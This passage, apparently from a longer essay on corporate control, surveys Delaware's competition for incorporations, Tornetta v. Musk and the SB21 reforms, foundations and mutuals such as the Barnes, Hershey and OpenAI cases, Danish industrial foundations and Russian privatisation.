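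In 2001, Robert Daines used data from 1981 to 1996 to show that Delaware companies were worth more, relative to their assets, than similar companies from other states, and were more likely to receive takeover bids. Guhan Subramanian's *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) extended the comparison to 2002 and found the advantage only among small companies, and only until 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98 per cent of the sample by size, showed no advantage in any year from 1991 onwards. Delaware law therefore does not seem to have made big companies noticeably better or worse for their shareholders in that period, which counts against both Cary's view and Winter's.

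In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002), Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar doubted that states competed much for company charters. They pointed out that most states earned almost nothing from incorporations and had made no serious effort to earn more. No other state had built a court to match Delaware's Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide company cases without a jury. Kahan and Kamar saw Delaware as close to a monopolist, with little need to please anyone. That description fit well in 2002 but fits less well now.

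### Tornetta v. Musk

In March 2018 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan for Elon Musk, its chief executive. It had twelve parts, each giving him options on 1 per cent of Tesla's shares if the company reached targets for its market value and its business. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, sued that June. By early 2023 Tesla had met all the targets.

In January 2024 Kathaleen McCormick, the head of the Court of Chancery, cancelled Musk's whole pay plan, which was worth up to about $56 billion. Musk had about 22 per cent of the shares, but she found that he had controlled Tesla in this matter. For example, Tesla's general counsel, who had worked on the plan with Musk, had previously been his divorce lawyer. This control meant the defendants had to show that the pay was entirely fair, and McCormick held that they had not. She gave no weight to the shareholders' approval because the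 company had not told them how close the directors were to Musk.

Musk urged other companies to leave Delaware. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission of Musk’s 2018 Equity Award* (Sherman and Neely, 2025) connects McCormick's order with the wider wave of departures known as "DExit". In June 2024 Tesla's shareholders, now knowing what McCormick had found, approved the pay plan a second time and agreed to move the company to Texas. In December 2024 she refused to let the second vote restore the plan.

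The Delaware Supreme Court gave Musk his options back on 19 December 2025. *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package* (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025) explains that a court can cancel a deal only if it can put everyone back where they started. Musk could not take back six years of work, and the shareholders could not return what they had gained from it. Tornetta had asked for no other remedy, so the court awarded him $1. The justices had "varying views" on whether anyone had broken a duty, and they did not disturb McCormick's findings on that question. They also cut the fee for Tornetta's lawyers from $345 million to about $54.5 million, according to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*.

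By then the options were worth about $139 billion. Tesla's shareholders had also approved a new plan in November, worth up to $1 trillion, under Texas law.

Tesla's owners had made a great deal of money under Musk, and most of them evidently wanted to pay him, so they had not simply lost control of their company. The case shows more about legal liability as a means of control. It took seven and a half years, ended with $1 in damages, and gave Musk a reason to move the company out of the court's jurisdiction while the case was still under way.

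### Delaware changes its law

Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 21 on 25 March 2025, before the appeal was decided. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) reports that many saw the bill as an effort to win back companies that were thinking of leaving. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the act for Delaware, writes that state officials stressed the need to protect the state's franchise revenue.

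Before the act, a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder faced the entire-fairness test unless an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders had both approved it. In 2024, Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed in a case about the dating company Match Group that this rule applied to all such deals. Under the act, either approval is enough for most deals if the people approving are disinterested and well informed, but a deal that takes the company private still needs both. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) explains that directors, officers and controlling shareholders who meet the conditions are safe from damages and from court orders undoing the deal.

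Under the act, a shareholder without a majority also now needs at least a third of the votes, and real power over how the company is managed, to count as controlling. Musk, with 22 per cent of Tesla, would not have qualified, so McCormick could not have found that he controlled the company, the finding that decided her case.

The act also narrows the range of internal records that shareholders can demand. Shareholders had often used such demands to get evidence for suits against directors.

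Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in the power company Clearway Energy, challenged the act after Clearway bought assets from its controlling shareholder for $117 million. He argued that the legislature had taken away part of the Court of Chancery's constitutional power to do justice and eliminated claims that shareholders already held. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, the act applied to earlier deals, except in cases already before a court by 17 February 2025. Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the act on 27 February 2026.

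### What Texas and Nevada offer

Texas opened a specialist business court in September 2024 and changed its company law in May and June 2025. The new law writes the business judgment rule into statute, so courts must presume that directors acted properly unless a shareholder can show otherwise. It also lets listed companies require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, of up to 3 per cent, before suing directors on the company's behalf. Tesla set its threshold at 3 per cent almost immediately. On the day Tesla became a Texas company, a 3 per cent stake was worth more than $17 billion, while Tornetta's nine shares, which stock splits had turned into 135, were worth about $25,000.

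Nevada has long protected directors more than Delaware does. Directors of Nevada companies are generally liable for damages only if they broke their duties through intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law, so a shareholder who proves only serious carelessness will usually lose. In 2025 Nevada also limited the duties of controlling shareholders. It is now working towards a single statewide business court, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is “DExit” real?* (2026).

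Texas has less money to gain from attracting incorporations than Delaware has to lose. Its franchise tax depends on how much business a company does in Texas, wherever the company is incorporated, and Delaware's $2 billion would add little to the much larger Texas budget. Kahan and Kamar were probably right that most states have little financial reason to compete, but states can also compete for prestige, work for local lawyers and the goodwill of rich business owners. Robert Ahdieh, a law dean in Texas, told MarketBeat that states were in many ways "behaving like businesses".

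### Who has moved

From the start of 2024 to 1 July 2026, 33 public companies worth at least $250 million left Delaware for another state, and five moved in, by the count in Analysis Group's *DExit Trends*. About 3,600 listed American companies are that large. These are the biggest to have changed state:

| Company | Moved | From | To | Value at the time | Largest voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
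| Tesla | June 2024 | Delaware | Texas | $582bn | Elon Musk, 22% |
| ExxonMobil | July 2026 | New Jersey | Texas | $565bn | Vanguard, 9% |
| Dell Technologies | June 2026 | Delaware | Texas | $258bn | Michael Dell, 78% |
| Coinbase | December 2025 | Delaware | Texas | $68bn | Brian Armstrong, 49% |
| Roblox | May 2025 | Delaware | Nevada | $59bn | David Baszucki, 61% |
| Trade Desk | November 2024 | Delaware | Nevada | $58bn | Jeff Green, 49% |
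| Simon Property Group | May 2025 | Delaware | Indiana | $53bn | Vanguard, 14% |
| Datadog | April 2026 | Delaware | Nevada | $46bn | Its two founders, 30% |

Most of the companies that left have a founder or another shareholder with a large block of votes. This is what one would expect if the main attraction is protection from lawsuits by the other shareholders. It also means the shareholder vote was often a weak check on the move. At Coinbase and the software company Samsara, shareholders with enough votes approved the move in writing, without a vote at a meeting.

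The results were closer at companies where no one person could decide. FirstCash, a pawn shop chain whose largest shareholder is BlackRock, won approval with 54 per cent. Archer Aviation, a developer of electric aircraft, got only 31 per cent in June 2026 and had to stay in Delaware. Law360's *More Companies Look To Leave Delaware For Texas In 2026* (2026) reported that 17 companies had asked shareholders that season to approve a move from Delaware to Texas, and 11 had succeeded.

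Exxon had no controlling shareholder either, and 71 per cent of the votes favoured its move out of New Jersey. It is the direct descendant of the New Jersey company that became Standard Oil's parent in 1899. It had stayed in the state while the Seven Sisters laws were passed and repealed, and for more than a century after most new companies had begun to choose other states.

Delaware has lost little money so far. Even if all 33 companies had paid the top rate of $250,000, their departure would cost the state about $8 million a year, and its franchise tax receipts rose slightly in each of the last two fiscal years. Most new companies still choose Delaware. Its share of large companies going public fell to 77 per cent in 2025 but recovered to 87 per cent in the first half of 2026. By value, its share in that half-year was only 7 per cent, because Musk's rocket company SpaceX, valued at $1.77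 trillion, went public as a Texas company.

It is hard to say whether Senate Bill 21 kept companies in Delaware. Twelve left in the first half of 2026, after the act had been in force for a year, but more might have left without it. The act was meant to stop companies from leaving, but it also took some rights from shareholders in the great majority of companies, which had never considered leaving.

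### Rules that depend on where a company does business

A state has only weak control over a company through its charter, because the people the state means to restrain can propose moving the company elsewhere, and the state loses money if it leaves. New Jersey largely repealed the Seven Sisters laws within about four years of passing them. Delaware changed its law fourteen months after McCormick's ruling, when only a few large companies had left.

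States did better when they regulated what companies did inside their borders. In 1908 the journalist Herbert Casson reported that Texas, Missouri, Kansas, Arkansas and Kentucky had begun to enforce their competition laws against Standard Oil and the farm-machinery maker International Harvester. A New Jersey charter did not help these companies, since they wanted to sell oil and harvesters in those states. Lamoreaux found that the states most likely to drop their prosecutions were those where big companies had the most money invested in plants. Because these companies could least easily leave, threats to close local operations do not explain which states gave up. Prosecutions lasted longer in the West, where farmers had more political influence.

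Federal law is even harder to escape. Exxon's move to Texas did not free it from the SEC's rule that each side in a board election must list every candidate. The SEC's plan to leave shareholder proposals to the states matters because companies can choose their state. Texas already lets some listed companies refuse proposals from anyone with less than $1 million of shares or 3 per cent of the votes, so a board that dislikes such proposals now has another reason to choose Texas.

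The same applies between countries, and Argentina is already trying to become the home of companies run by AI. A country with stricter rules could still enforce them on any AI-run company that wanted to sell to its residents or use its banks, but it would have to write the rules for everyone who does business there, not only for the companies it charters.

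## Foundations and mutuals that left their founders' and members' purposes

Nobody can buy or sell shares in a charitable foundation or a British building society, so a bidder cannot buy enough votes to replace the managers. A foundation holds money that someone gave for a purpose, and its trustees usually choose their own successors. A mutual, such as a building society, belongs to its customers, who have one vote each but seldom use it, for much the same reasons that small shareholders seldom vote.

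The law professor Henry Hansmann has explained why people set up such organisations anyway. He calls everyone who deals with a firm, including workers, lenders, suppliers and customers, its patrons. Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, compared the cost to owners of watching managers and agreeing among themselves with the cost to other patrons of protecting themselves by contract. Ownership tends to go to the group of patrons that makes the total cost lowest. In the early nineteenth century, for example, people buying life insurance had to trust a company for decades after paying it, and its shareholders could gain by gambling with the premiums. Policyholders who owned the insurer themselves avoided this conflict of interest.

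Donors have a different problem. Someone who pays for famine relief abroad can't easily see whether the food arrived, so an owner of the relief organisation would be tempted to keep the money. Nonprofits deal with this by having no owners, so nobody may take the profits. According to For Work / Against Work's summary of Hansmann's 1996 book, nonprofits ran two-thirds of American hospitals at the time, and mutuals sold half of all life insurance.

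Removing the profit-seeking owner also removes most of the usual means of control:

| Means of control | Foundation | Mutual |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing capital | Donors cannot take back their gifts | Members can withdraw savings, but not a share of the reserves |
| Voting managers out | Usually missing | One vote per member, rarely used |
| Takeover | Missing | Missing unless members vote to allow it |
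| Pay | No shares with which to reward success | No shares with which to reward success |
| Legal liability | Few people have the right to sue | Members can sue, but each has little to gain |
| State power | An attorney general or charity regulator | A financial regulator |

### Henry Ford II and the Ford Foundation

Edsel Ford, the president of the Ford Motor Company, created the Ford Foundation in January 1936 for "scientific, educational, and charitable purposes". Scott Cutlip cites a historian who suggested that higher inheritance taxes, introduced the year before, influenced the decision. The family left the foundation a huge block of nonvoting shares, which let the family avoid much of the tax and keep control of the carmaker.

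Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, the last family member on the board, resigned as a trustee in December 1976 after 33 years. Capital Research Center, a conservative group, quotes his complaint that the foundation was "a creature of capitalism" but hardly acknowledged this in its work. He also thought it was spreading a reduced income over too many problems.

The letter made the front page of the *New York Times* but changed little. Stars and Stripes (1977) reported five months later that the foundation's staff had discussed it widely without reaching a consensus. Many said that if Ford felt so strongly, he should have stayed on the board. But he would have had one vote among fourteen, and the foundation kept the money after he left.

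Conservatives often cite the case as a betrayal of the donors. Joel Fleishman replied in HistPhil (2018) that Henry Ford II had himself appointed the committee that drafted the foundation's mission and had largely chosen its senior officers. Fleishman also doubted that the donors had ever settled what they wanted, and he seems to be right, since almost any grant would fit the purpose Edsel Ford wrote down. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) argues that a purpose can replace supervision by shareholders only if it is well defined.

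### The Barnes Foundation and the rule of cy-près

Albert Barnes, who made a fortune from an antiseptic, left much more precise instructions. He owned 181 Renoirs, 69 Cézannes and 60 Matisses, and in 1922 he created a foundation in Merion, outside Philadelphia, to teach people about art. He turned away most visitors because he was running a school, not a museum. According to *Just What the Doctor Ordered* (Goldman, 2005), his trust deed required the pictures to stay exactly where they were after his death.

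Trustees who want to depart from a donor's terms generally have to ask a court. A rule called deviation lets the court change how they carry out the purpose. If the purpose itself no longer works, the court can apply cy-près (Norman French for "as near as possible") and redirect the money to a similar purpose. The Maine Legislature's *Cy pres*, which follows a model law for all American states, allows this when a purpose has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful. The money does not go back to the donor's heirs. *Cy-près powers and assistance and supervision of charities by court and Commission* (2022), part of England's charity law, also covers gifts whose purpose needs only some of the money, and gifts that would do more good if combined with similar funds.

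The Barnes trustees went to court in 2002, saying the foundation was close to bankruptcy. The endowment had shrunk because of Barnes's restrictions on investment and decades of lawsuits, including a long fight with neighbours over parking and zoning. The Pew Charitable Trusts and two other foundations offered to help raise $150 million on condition that the gallery moved to the centre of Philadelphia and the board grew from five members to fifteen. Lincoln University, a historically black institution that nominated most of the board, at first objected to losing influence. It dropped its opposition after the state's governor negotiated a compromise and promised it more funding, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004).

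Judge Stanley Ott allowed the larger board in January 2004 under the rule of deviation. He was less sure about the move, and asked the trustees to show that no less drastic change would save the foundation. He asked, for example, whether they could raise $50 million by selling land and pictures not on display. In December he concluded that such sales would not be enough and approved the move, though he doubted the fundraising targets were realistic.

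Only three of the foundation's students opposed it in court. They spent about $30,000, against the foundation's $1.5 million or more, and had no right to appeal. Pennsylvania's attorney general was supposed to test the trustees' case on the public's behalf, but had announced support for it before the hearings. Ott complained that the attorney general's office had "merely sat as second chair" to the foundation's lawyers. Goldman sees a wider bias, because the law presumes that the trustees who ask for a change also speak for the dead donor. Ott later dismissed a petition to reopen the case because the petitioners had no right to sue, as Time reported, and in 2011 he again refused to reopen it (Los Angeles Times' *Barnes Foundation’s disputed relocation is upheld by judge*).

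The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for letting the living change a founder's terms. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, he called it an abuse for someone who leaves money for public uses to dictate the details for ever. A person who founds a school cannot know what it should teach centuries later. Mill thought the law should enforce such instructions only if "a fitting authority" could keep revising them after a certain time.

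The usual objection to Mill's argument is that people will give less if they expect courts to ignore their wishes. The argument also leaves open who should have the authority to override those wishes. Philadelphia's civic leaders stood to gain from the Barnes move, which the foundation expected to raise attendance from 60,000 a year to more than 200,000. The new donors also set their own conditions. Ott's decision looks defensible, since a bankrupt foundation could not have carried out Barnes's plans either, but he had to make it without a well-funded opponent to question the figures.

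### The sale of Hershey

Two years earlier, the same state's attorney general had intervened forcefully to stop trustees from doing something their trust deed allowed. Milton Hershey, the chocolate manufacturer, had left his fortune to a boarding school for poor children. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) reports that the school's trust owned roughly 30 per cent of the Hershey Company and had more than 75 per cent of the votes through dual-class shares. By 2005 the trust was worth $8.8 billion and supported about 1,700 pupils.

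More than half of that money was in one company's shares, which exposed the school to a risk it could have avoided. If ten companies have unrelated returns with the same expected value and variance, splitting money equally among them gives the same expected return as investing in just one, with a tenth of the variance. In December 2001, the attorney general's office reportedly urged the trustees to diversify.

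On 25 July 2002 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the trustees planned to sell the company. Its shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 in a day, but people in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs and organised protests. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale. His office conceded that the trust had imprudently concentrated its assets in one company, but argued that the public was the real beneficiary of every charity, so trustees could not use one to harm the public. The trustees replied that the deed named only the school as a beneficiary.

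On 4 September a judge blocked any sale because a buyer would probably cut jobs. On 17 September the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid, including one of $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley, which had promised to keep the local factories open. The shares fell to $65 the next day. In November Fisher announced that ten of the seventeen trustees would leave, including all seven who had wanted to continue the sale. Pennsylvania also passed a law that made trustees consider the local economy and let the attorney general demand strong proof that such a sale was necessary.

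Klick and Sitkoff estimate that stopping the sale cost Hershey's shareholders $2.7 billion. The trust's share was about $850 million, or $62,000 for each of the company's workers. Klick and Sitkoff take the jump in the share price as evidence that the trustees had supervised the company badly. That is only partly convincing, because a buyer might have overpaid or saved money by merging the two businesses, and no trustee could have produced those gains without selling. But the school would have received the money whatever the source of the gains.

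The state used its power to correct the trustees on behalf of people who could vote, which the school's pupils could not. Fisher ran advertisements claiming he had saved more than 6,000 jobs, but he lost the election by almost ten points.

### British building societies after 1986

Unlike a foundation's beneficiaries, members of a mutual can vote to share out its wealth. British building societies began as clubs whose members saved together to buy houses. By the 1980s the largest were national lenders with millions of members and large reserves of undistributed profits.

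The Building Societies Act 1986 let a society become a bank owned by shareholders if its members agreed. Abbey National did so in 1989 and gave its members free shares. In the 1990s the boards of most other large societies proposed converting or selling to a bank, and offered each member shares or cash worth hundreds of pounds, often more than a thousand.

Suppose a member has £2,000 in savings, and the society can pay a quarter of a percentage point more interest than a bank because it has no shareholders. Keeping the society mutual earns this member an extra £5 a year, so it would take 200 years to match the £1,000 that a vote for conversion would bring at once. Earlier members had built up most of the reserves, and future members would have benefited from them, but only the current members received anything.

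Many people opened accounts in the hope of a payment, and the press called them carpetbaggers. Some boards then lost control of the process. In 1999 Stephen Major, a plumber, proposed that Bradford & Bingley convert, and the members voted for it against the board's advice. Nationwide's members had narrowly rejected a similar proposal in 1998, and it is still a mutual. By the time of that vote, Nationwide had started requiring new members to sign over any future windfall to charity. Like the fixed pay that Dutch East India Company directors eventually received, this rule worked without supervision.

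Managers had their own reasons to convert. They could expand into other kinds of banking, receive share options, and rely on a rule that stopped anyone from buying more than 15 per cent of a newly converted society for five years. In 2006 a cross-party group of MPs concluded in *Windfalls or Shortfalls?* that directors' pay had risen steeply after conversion, while borrowers and savers had got worse rates. The group existed to support mutuals, though, and its comparison cannot show how much of the pay increase conversion caused, because bank executives' pay was rising quickly everywhere at the time.

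Ten societies gave up mutual status under the act. Four of them sold directly to other financial companies, and the other six became listed banks, none of which is still independent:

| Society | Converted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | 1989 | Santander bought it in 2004 |
| Alliance & Leicester | 1997 | Santander bought it in 2008 |
| Halifax | 1997 | Merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001; Lloyds TSB rescued the group in 2009 |
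| Woolwich | 1997 | Barclays bought it in 2000 |
| Northern Rock | 1997 | The government nationalised it in February 2008 |
| Bradford & Bingley | 2000 | The government nationalised it in September 2008 |

This looks like strong evidence that mutuals are more prudent, and some American research supports it. Benjamin Esty found in 1997 that savings institutions with shareholders took more risks than mutual ones, and that mutuals tended to buy riskier assets after converting to shareholder ownership.

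But British mutuals failed too. The Dunfermline Building Society collapsed in 2009 after lending heavily on commercial property, and Nationwide had absorbed two other troubled societies the year before. Equitable Life, a mutual insurer founded in 1762, promised some policyholders more than it could afford and closed to new customers in 2000. Regulation also explains part of the difference. Building societies must raise at least half their funds from members' savings, while Northern Rock raised most of its money from financial markets, which stopped lending to it in 2007. The members of the surviving societies probably watched their managers no more closely than Northern Rock's shareholders did.

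### OpenAI's board and its staff

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory whose stated purpose was to make sure advanced AI benefits all of humanity. It needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors had no seats on that board. Their returns were also capped. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

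On 17 November 2023 four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Their right to do this was undisputed, and they did not need to persuade any shareholders. Within three days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. They included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

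The board could replace Altman, but it could not keep the people and computing power that made the company valuable. The staff's refusal to work was the decisive check, and a company staffed by AI agents would not have it. The directors also weakened their position by giving almost no reasons for removing Altman, so employees and investors had little to weigh against the money they stood to lose. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

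In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into an ordinary for-profit company in which the nonprofit would own shares but not have control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have challenged this. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and the attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead that October.

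The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, a stake then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises enough. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can dismiss them. One of its committees can order the company to hold back any AI model the committee considers unsafe. The attorneys general also required directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. In exchange, investors no longer face a ceiling on their returns. The foundation gave up its claim to nearly all the profits from an extraordinary success and received a large stake however well the company does.

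Formally, this leaves the foundation with more control than most shareholders have. But when the new structure began, the foundation and the company had the same directors, except for one who sat only on the foundation's board. If the foundation's directors disagreed with the company's management, they would largely have to overrule themselves, and the staff could threaten to leave again.

Elon Musk, a founder and early donor, sued in 2024 for breach of charitable trust, seeking to enforce OpenAI's original purpose. According to Capital Brief's *Jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late*, he wanted the court to undo the conversion and remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. After three weeks of testimony in 2026, a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. He had known about the conduct he complained of since 2021, and the time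 limit for suing was three years. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims on 18 May (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. A time limit on suing works better for disputes about a single event than for disputes about a purpose that changes over many years. The first small steps give a donor little to complain about, and by the time the change is obvious, it may be too late to sue.

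### Danish foundations that own companies

Denmark has much longer experience of foundations that control large businesses, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. These industrial foundations usually combine a charitable purpose with a duty to look after the company, and they typically keep control through dual-class shares. A government agency supervises the foundations and can remove board members who neglect their duties.

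These companies do not seem to do badly, although Hansmann's theory suggests they should, since nobody at the top gains personally from their profits. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen and three colleagues, found that Danish companies owned by foundations replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Founders tend to donate businesses that are already successful, which would survive longer under any owner. A company can also survive because nobody is able to close it, but earlier studies found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as others, so most of them probably did not survive for that reason alone.

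In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Hansmann and Thomsen measured how separate foundations were from the companies they owned, for example by whether the same people sat on both boards. Companies performed better when the separation was greater. A more separate foundation board has to judge the company mainly by its results, as an outside owner would, and is less likely to defend decisions its own members made. If the same applies to OpenAI, the overlap between its two boards is a serious weakness.

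The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power over Novo Nordisk in 2025. Through a holding company, it had about 28 per cent of the shares and 77 per cent of the votes, nearly the same proportions as the Hershey trust. Novo Nordisk had led the market for weight-loss drugs but lost ground to the American company Eli Lilly, and its shares had fallen by more than half since the middle of 2024. The company replaced its chief executive in the summer of 2025. The foundation also wanted a thorough change of the board, but the directors preferred to add a few new members and keep some continuity.

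On 21 October Novo Nordisk announced that its chairman, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors would step down. Shareholders elected their replacements on 14 November, and the foundation's 77 per cent of the votes guaranteed the result. The foundation had done in less than four weeks what Air Products had failed to do at Airgas in more than a year. The new chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had run Novo Nordisk until 2016 and already chaired the foundation. Because he now heads both boards, the foundation has given up some of the distance from the company that Hansmann and Thomsen found valuable. The other shareholders cannot remove him if the new strategy fails.

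## Russian privatisation, 1992 to 2004: insiders, asset stripping and the return of the state

In 1991 the Russian state owned almost every large enterprise but no longer controlled most of them. The ministries and Communist Party committees that had given managers orders were collapsing. Managers decided what to produce and where the money went, and some had started moving it into their own private firms. When President Boris Yeltsin's government began to privatise these enterprises in 1992, it needed the managers' cooperation.

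### What the reformers expected from private owners

Anatoly Chubais ran the programme as head of the state property committee. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) set out the reasoning behind it in *Privatizing Russia*. Some of their earlier work had helped shape that reasoning.

They argued that state enterprises waste money because politicians want them to. A politician who fears unrest wants factories to keep workers they don't need, and managers agree in return for subsidies. A manager who owns a fifth of the shares bears a fifth of the cost of those workers, and so wants a larger subsidy than one who owns nothing. Private ownership therefore means politicians must pay more to keep the waste going, even if the new owners are no more competent than the old managers.

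The reformers also thought they had to move fast. Privatisation had powerful opponents, and Boycko and his co-authors expected that slowing it down would stop it. Handing out shares quickly would also win votes for other reforms that people found painful.

Shleifer and Vishny wrote in 1998 that legal institutions to protect property would follow private ownership, because the new owners would lobby the government for them. Hoff and Stiglitz (2004), in *After the Big Bang*, object that nobody had a theory of how this would happen.

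### Vouchers and the 51 per cent option

A decree of June 1992 turned large and medium-sized enterprises into companies whose shares all belonged to the state. The workers and managers of each company then chose one of three ways to divide up the shares. Boycko and colleagues counted their choices up to July 1993:

| Option | What insiders received | Companies that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Workers got 25% free, without votes, and top managers could buy 5% | 21% |
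| Second | Workers and managers could buy 51%, with votes | 78% |
| Third | Managers could buy up to 40% if they promised to avoid bankruptcy | 1% |

Most chose the second option because they feared that outsiders would otherwise take control. The price was 1.7 times the July 1992 book value of the company's assets, and inflation soon made that very cheap. Workers could also pay with the company's retained earnings.

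Outsiders could buy shares with vouchers. Every Russian could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles for a fee of 25 roubles (about 5 cents at the time). Nearly all had done so by the end of January 1993. People could sell their voucher, exchange it for shares in an investment fund, or bid with it at an auction in the city where a company had its headquarters. The typical company sold about a fifth of its shares this way. By July 1994 the programme had covered 14,000 enterprises, or 70 per cent of Russian industry.

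The auction prices were very low. Between December 1992 and June 1993, bidders paid 14 million vouchers for stakes averaging 21 per cent in 2,418 companies. Even at $10 a voucher, roughly the price in the summer of 1993, this valued the companies together at less than $700 million, or about $210 for each of their 3.2 million employees. Boycko and colleagues concluded that buyers expected managers, workers and the government to take about 99 per cent of what should have belonged to shareholders.

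Two small surveys, covering 55 companies in all, found that insiders ended up with 61 to 70 per cent of the shares. In the survey that counted managers and workers separately, managers held about 17 per cent and workers held most of the rest. Managers could usually count on the workers' votes, partly because they could dismiss workers who opposed them. This is insider control, in which the people inside a company run it at the expense of its outside owners.

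Outsiders who bought large stakes often could not use them. Managers threatened challengers at shareholders' meetings, rigged votes, and rewrote company charters to give each shareholder one vote regardless of how many shares they held. Many companies also kept their own shareholder registers, the only proof of who owned the shares, so managers could refuse to record a sale. In 1994 the Krasnoyarsk aluminium smelter deleted a foreign trading group's stake of nearly a fifth from its register. Local politicians also helped managers. The government of Primorsky Krai, on the Pacific coast, suspended privatisation after shareholders dismissed a couple of managers.

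The voucher funds had little more success. In *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 of them, which held shares in about 5,000 companies. They found that the funds had little influence because insiders dominated the companies.

### Loans for shares

The government had kept large stakes in the most valuable oil and metal companies. In late 1995 it was short of money, and Yeltsin faced an election he seemed likely to lose. The government borrowed from a few well-connected banks, with shares in twelve companies as security. The lenders could sell the shares if it did not repay by September 1996. It did not repay, and the lenders mostly sold the shares to firms they controlled.

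Banks also helped run the auctions that decided who could lend. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, handled the bids for the oil company Yukos, and a rival group was disqualified. Menatep's side acquired 78 per cent of Yukos for about $310 million through this auction and a linked sale.

Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, agrees that the execution looked corrupt but thinks most of the other criticism was wrong. He finds that the prices were in line with international practice, managers from the Soviet period gained more from privatisation than the new tycoons did, and the tycoons' companies later did much better than comparable state enterprises. Bidders in 1995 had reason to fear that a Communist president would take the shares back. But some bidders were kept out of the auctions, so the sales did not reveal what they would have paid.

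### How to empty a company

Asset stripping means moving a company's assets or profits to firms that its controllers own privately. The simplest method is to sell the company's products cheaply to one of those firms, which resells them at the market price.

According to *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (Kraakman, Black and Tarassova, 2000), Yukos reported revenue of $8.60 a barrel in 1996, about $4 less than its oil should have brought in. If the oil was worth $12.60 a barrel, someone other than Yukos received 32% of its value. Yukos produced around 700,000 barrels a day, so the missing money came to about $1 billion a year, more than three times what Menatep had paid for control. Meanwhile, the company fell behind on wages and taxes.

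Menatep had little reason to leave profits in Yukos's main oil-producing subsidiary. It held roughly four-fifths of Yukos, which in turn held 38 per cent of the subsidiary's capital and 51 per cent of its votes. Menatep was therefore entitled to about 30 cents of each dollar of the subsidiary's profit, but it could keep the whole dollar if its own trading firm earned the profit instead. American holding-company pyramids of the 1920s created the same incentive.

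Controllers could also shrink other owners' stakes. If an outsider has 200,000 of a company's 1 million shares and the board sells 3 million new ones to the manager's friends for almost nothing, the outsider's stake falls from 20 to 5 per cent. A poison pill dilutes a bidder in the same way, but the bidder can avoid it. In 1998 the oil company Sidanco tried to dilute its minority shareholders with bonds that only favoured investors could convert into shares, but the Russian securities commission blocked the issue.

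In 1999 Yukos tried something similar at its subsidiaries, calling shareholders' meetings to approve huge issues of new shares to obscure offshore companies. Minority shareholders had enough votes to stop this, but the day before the meetings a judge ruled that they had broken competition law by acting together and barred them from voting. Armed guards met them at the door. Dmitry Vasiliev, the head of the securities commission, investigated but resigned that October because he could not get the support he needed. Kraakman and colleagues also report that a truck carrying most of Menatep's recent records drove off a bridge into a river.

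In Delaware, a controlling shareholder would have had to defend such deals as fair to the other shareholders. In 1995 and 1996 Russia adopted laws to protect shareholders but hardly enforced them, and managers could sometimes truthfully say that they had broken no law.

### Gazprom and Itera

Gazprom, the world's largest gas company, grew out of the Soviet gas ministry. The state kept 38 per cent of it, far more than any other shareholder, but gave up control. For years the government let Gazprom's chief executive, Rem Vyakhirev, vote its shares, according to The Irish Times' *Russian gas chieftain pushed out by Putin*. Vyakhirev needed only this one proxy, whereas the American managers of 1929 collected theirs from thousands of small shareholders. The prime minister of the government that gave it to him, Viktor Chernomyrdin, had run Gazprom before him.

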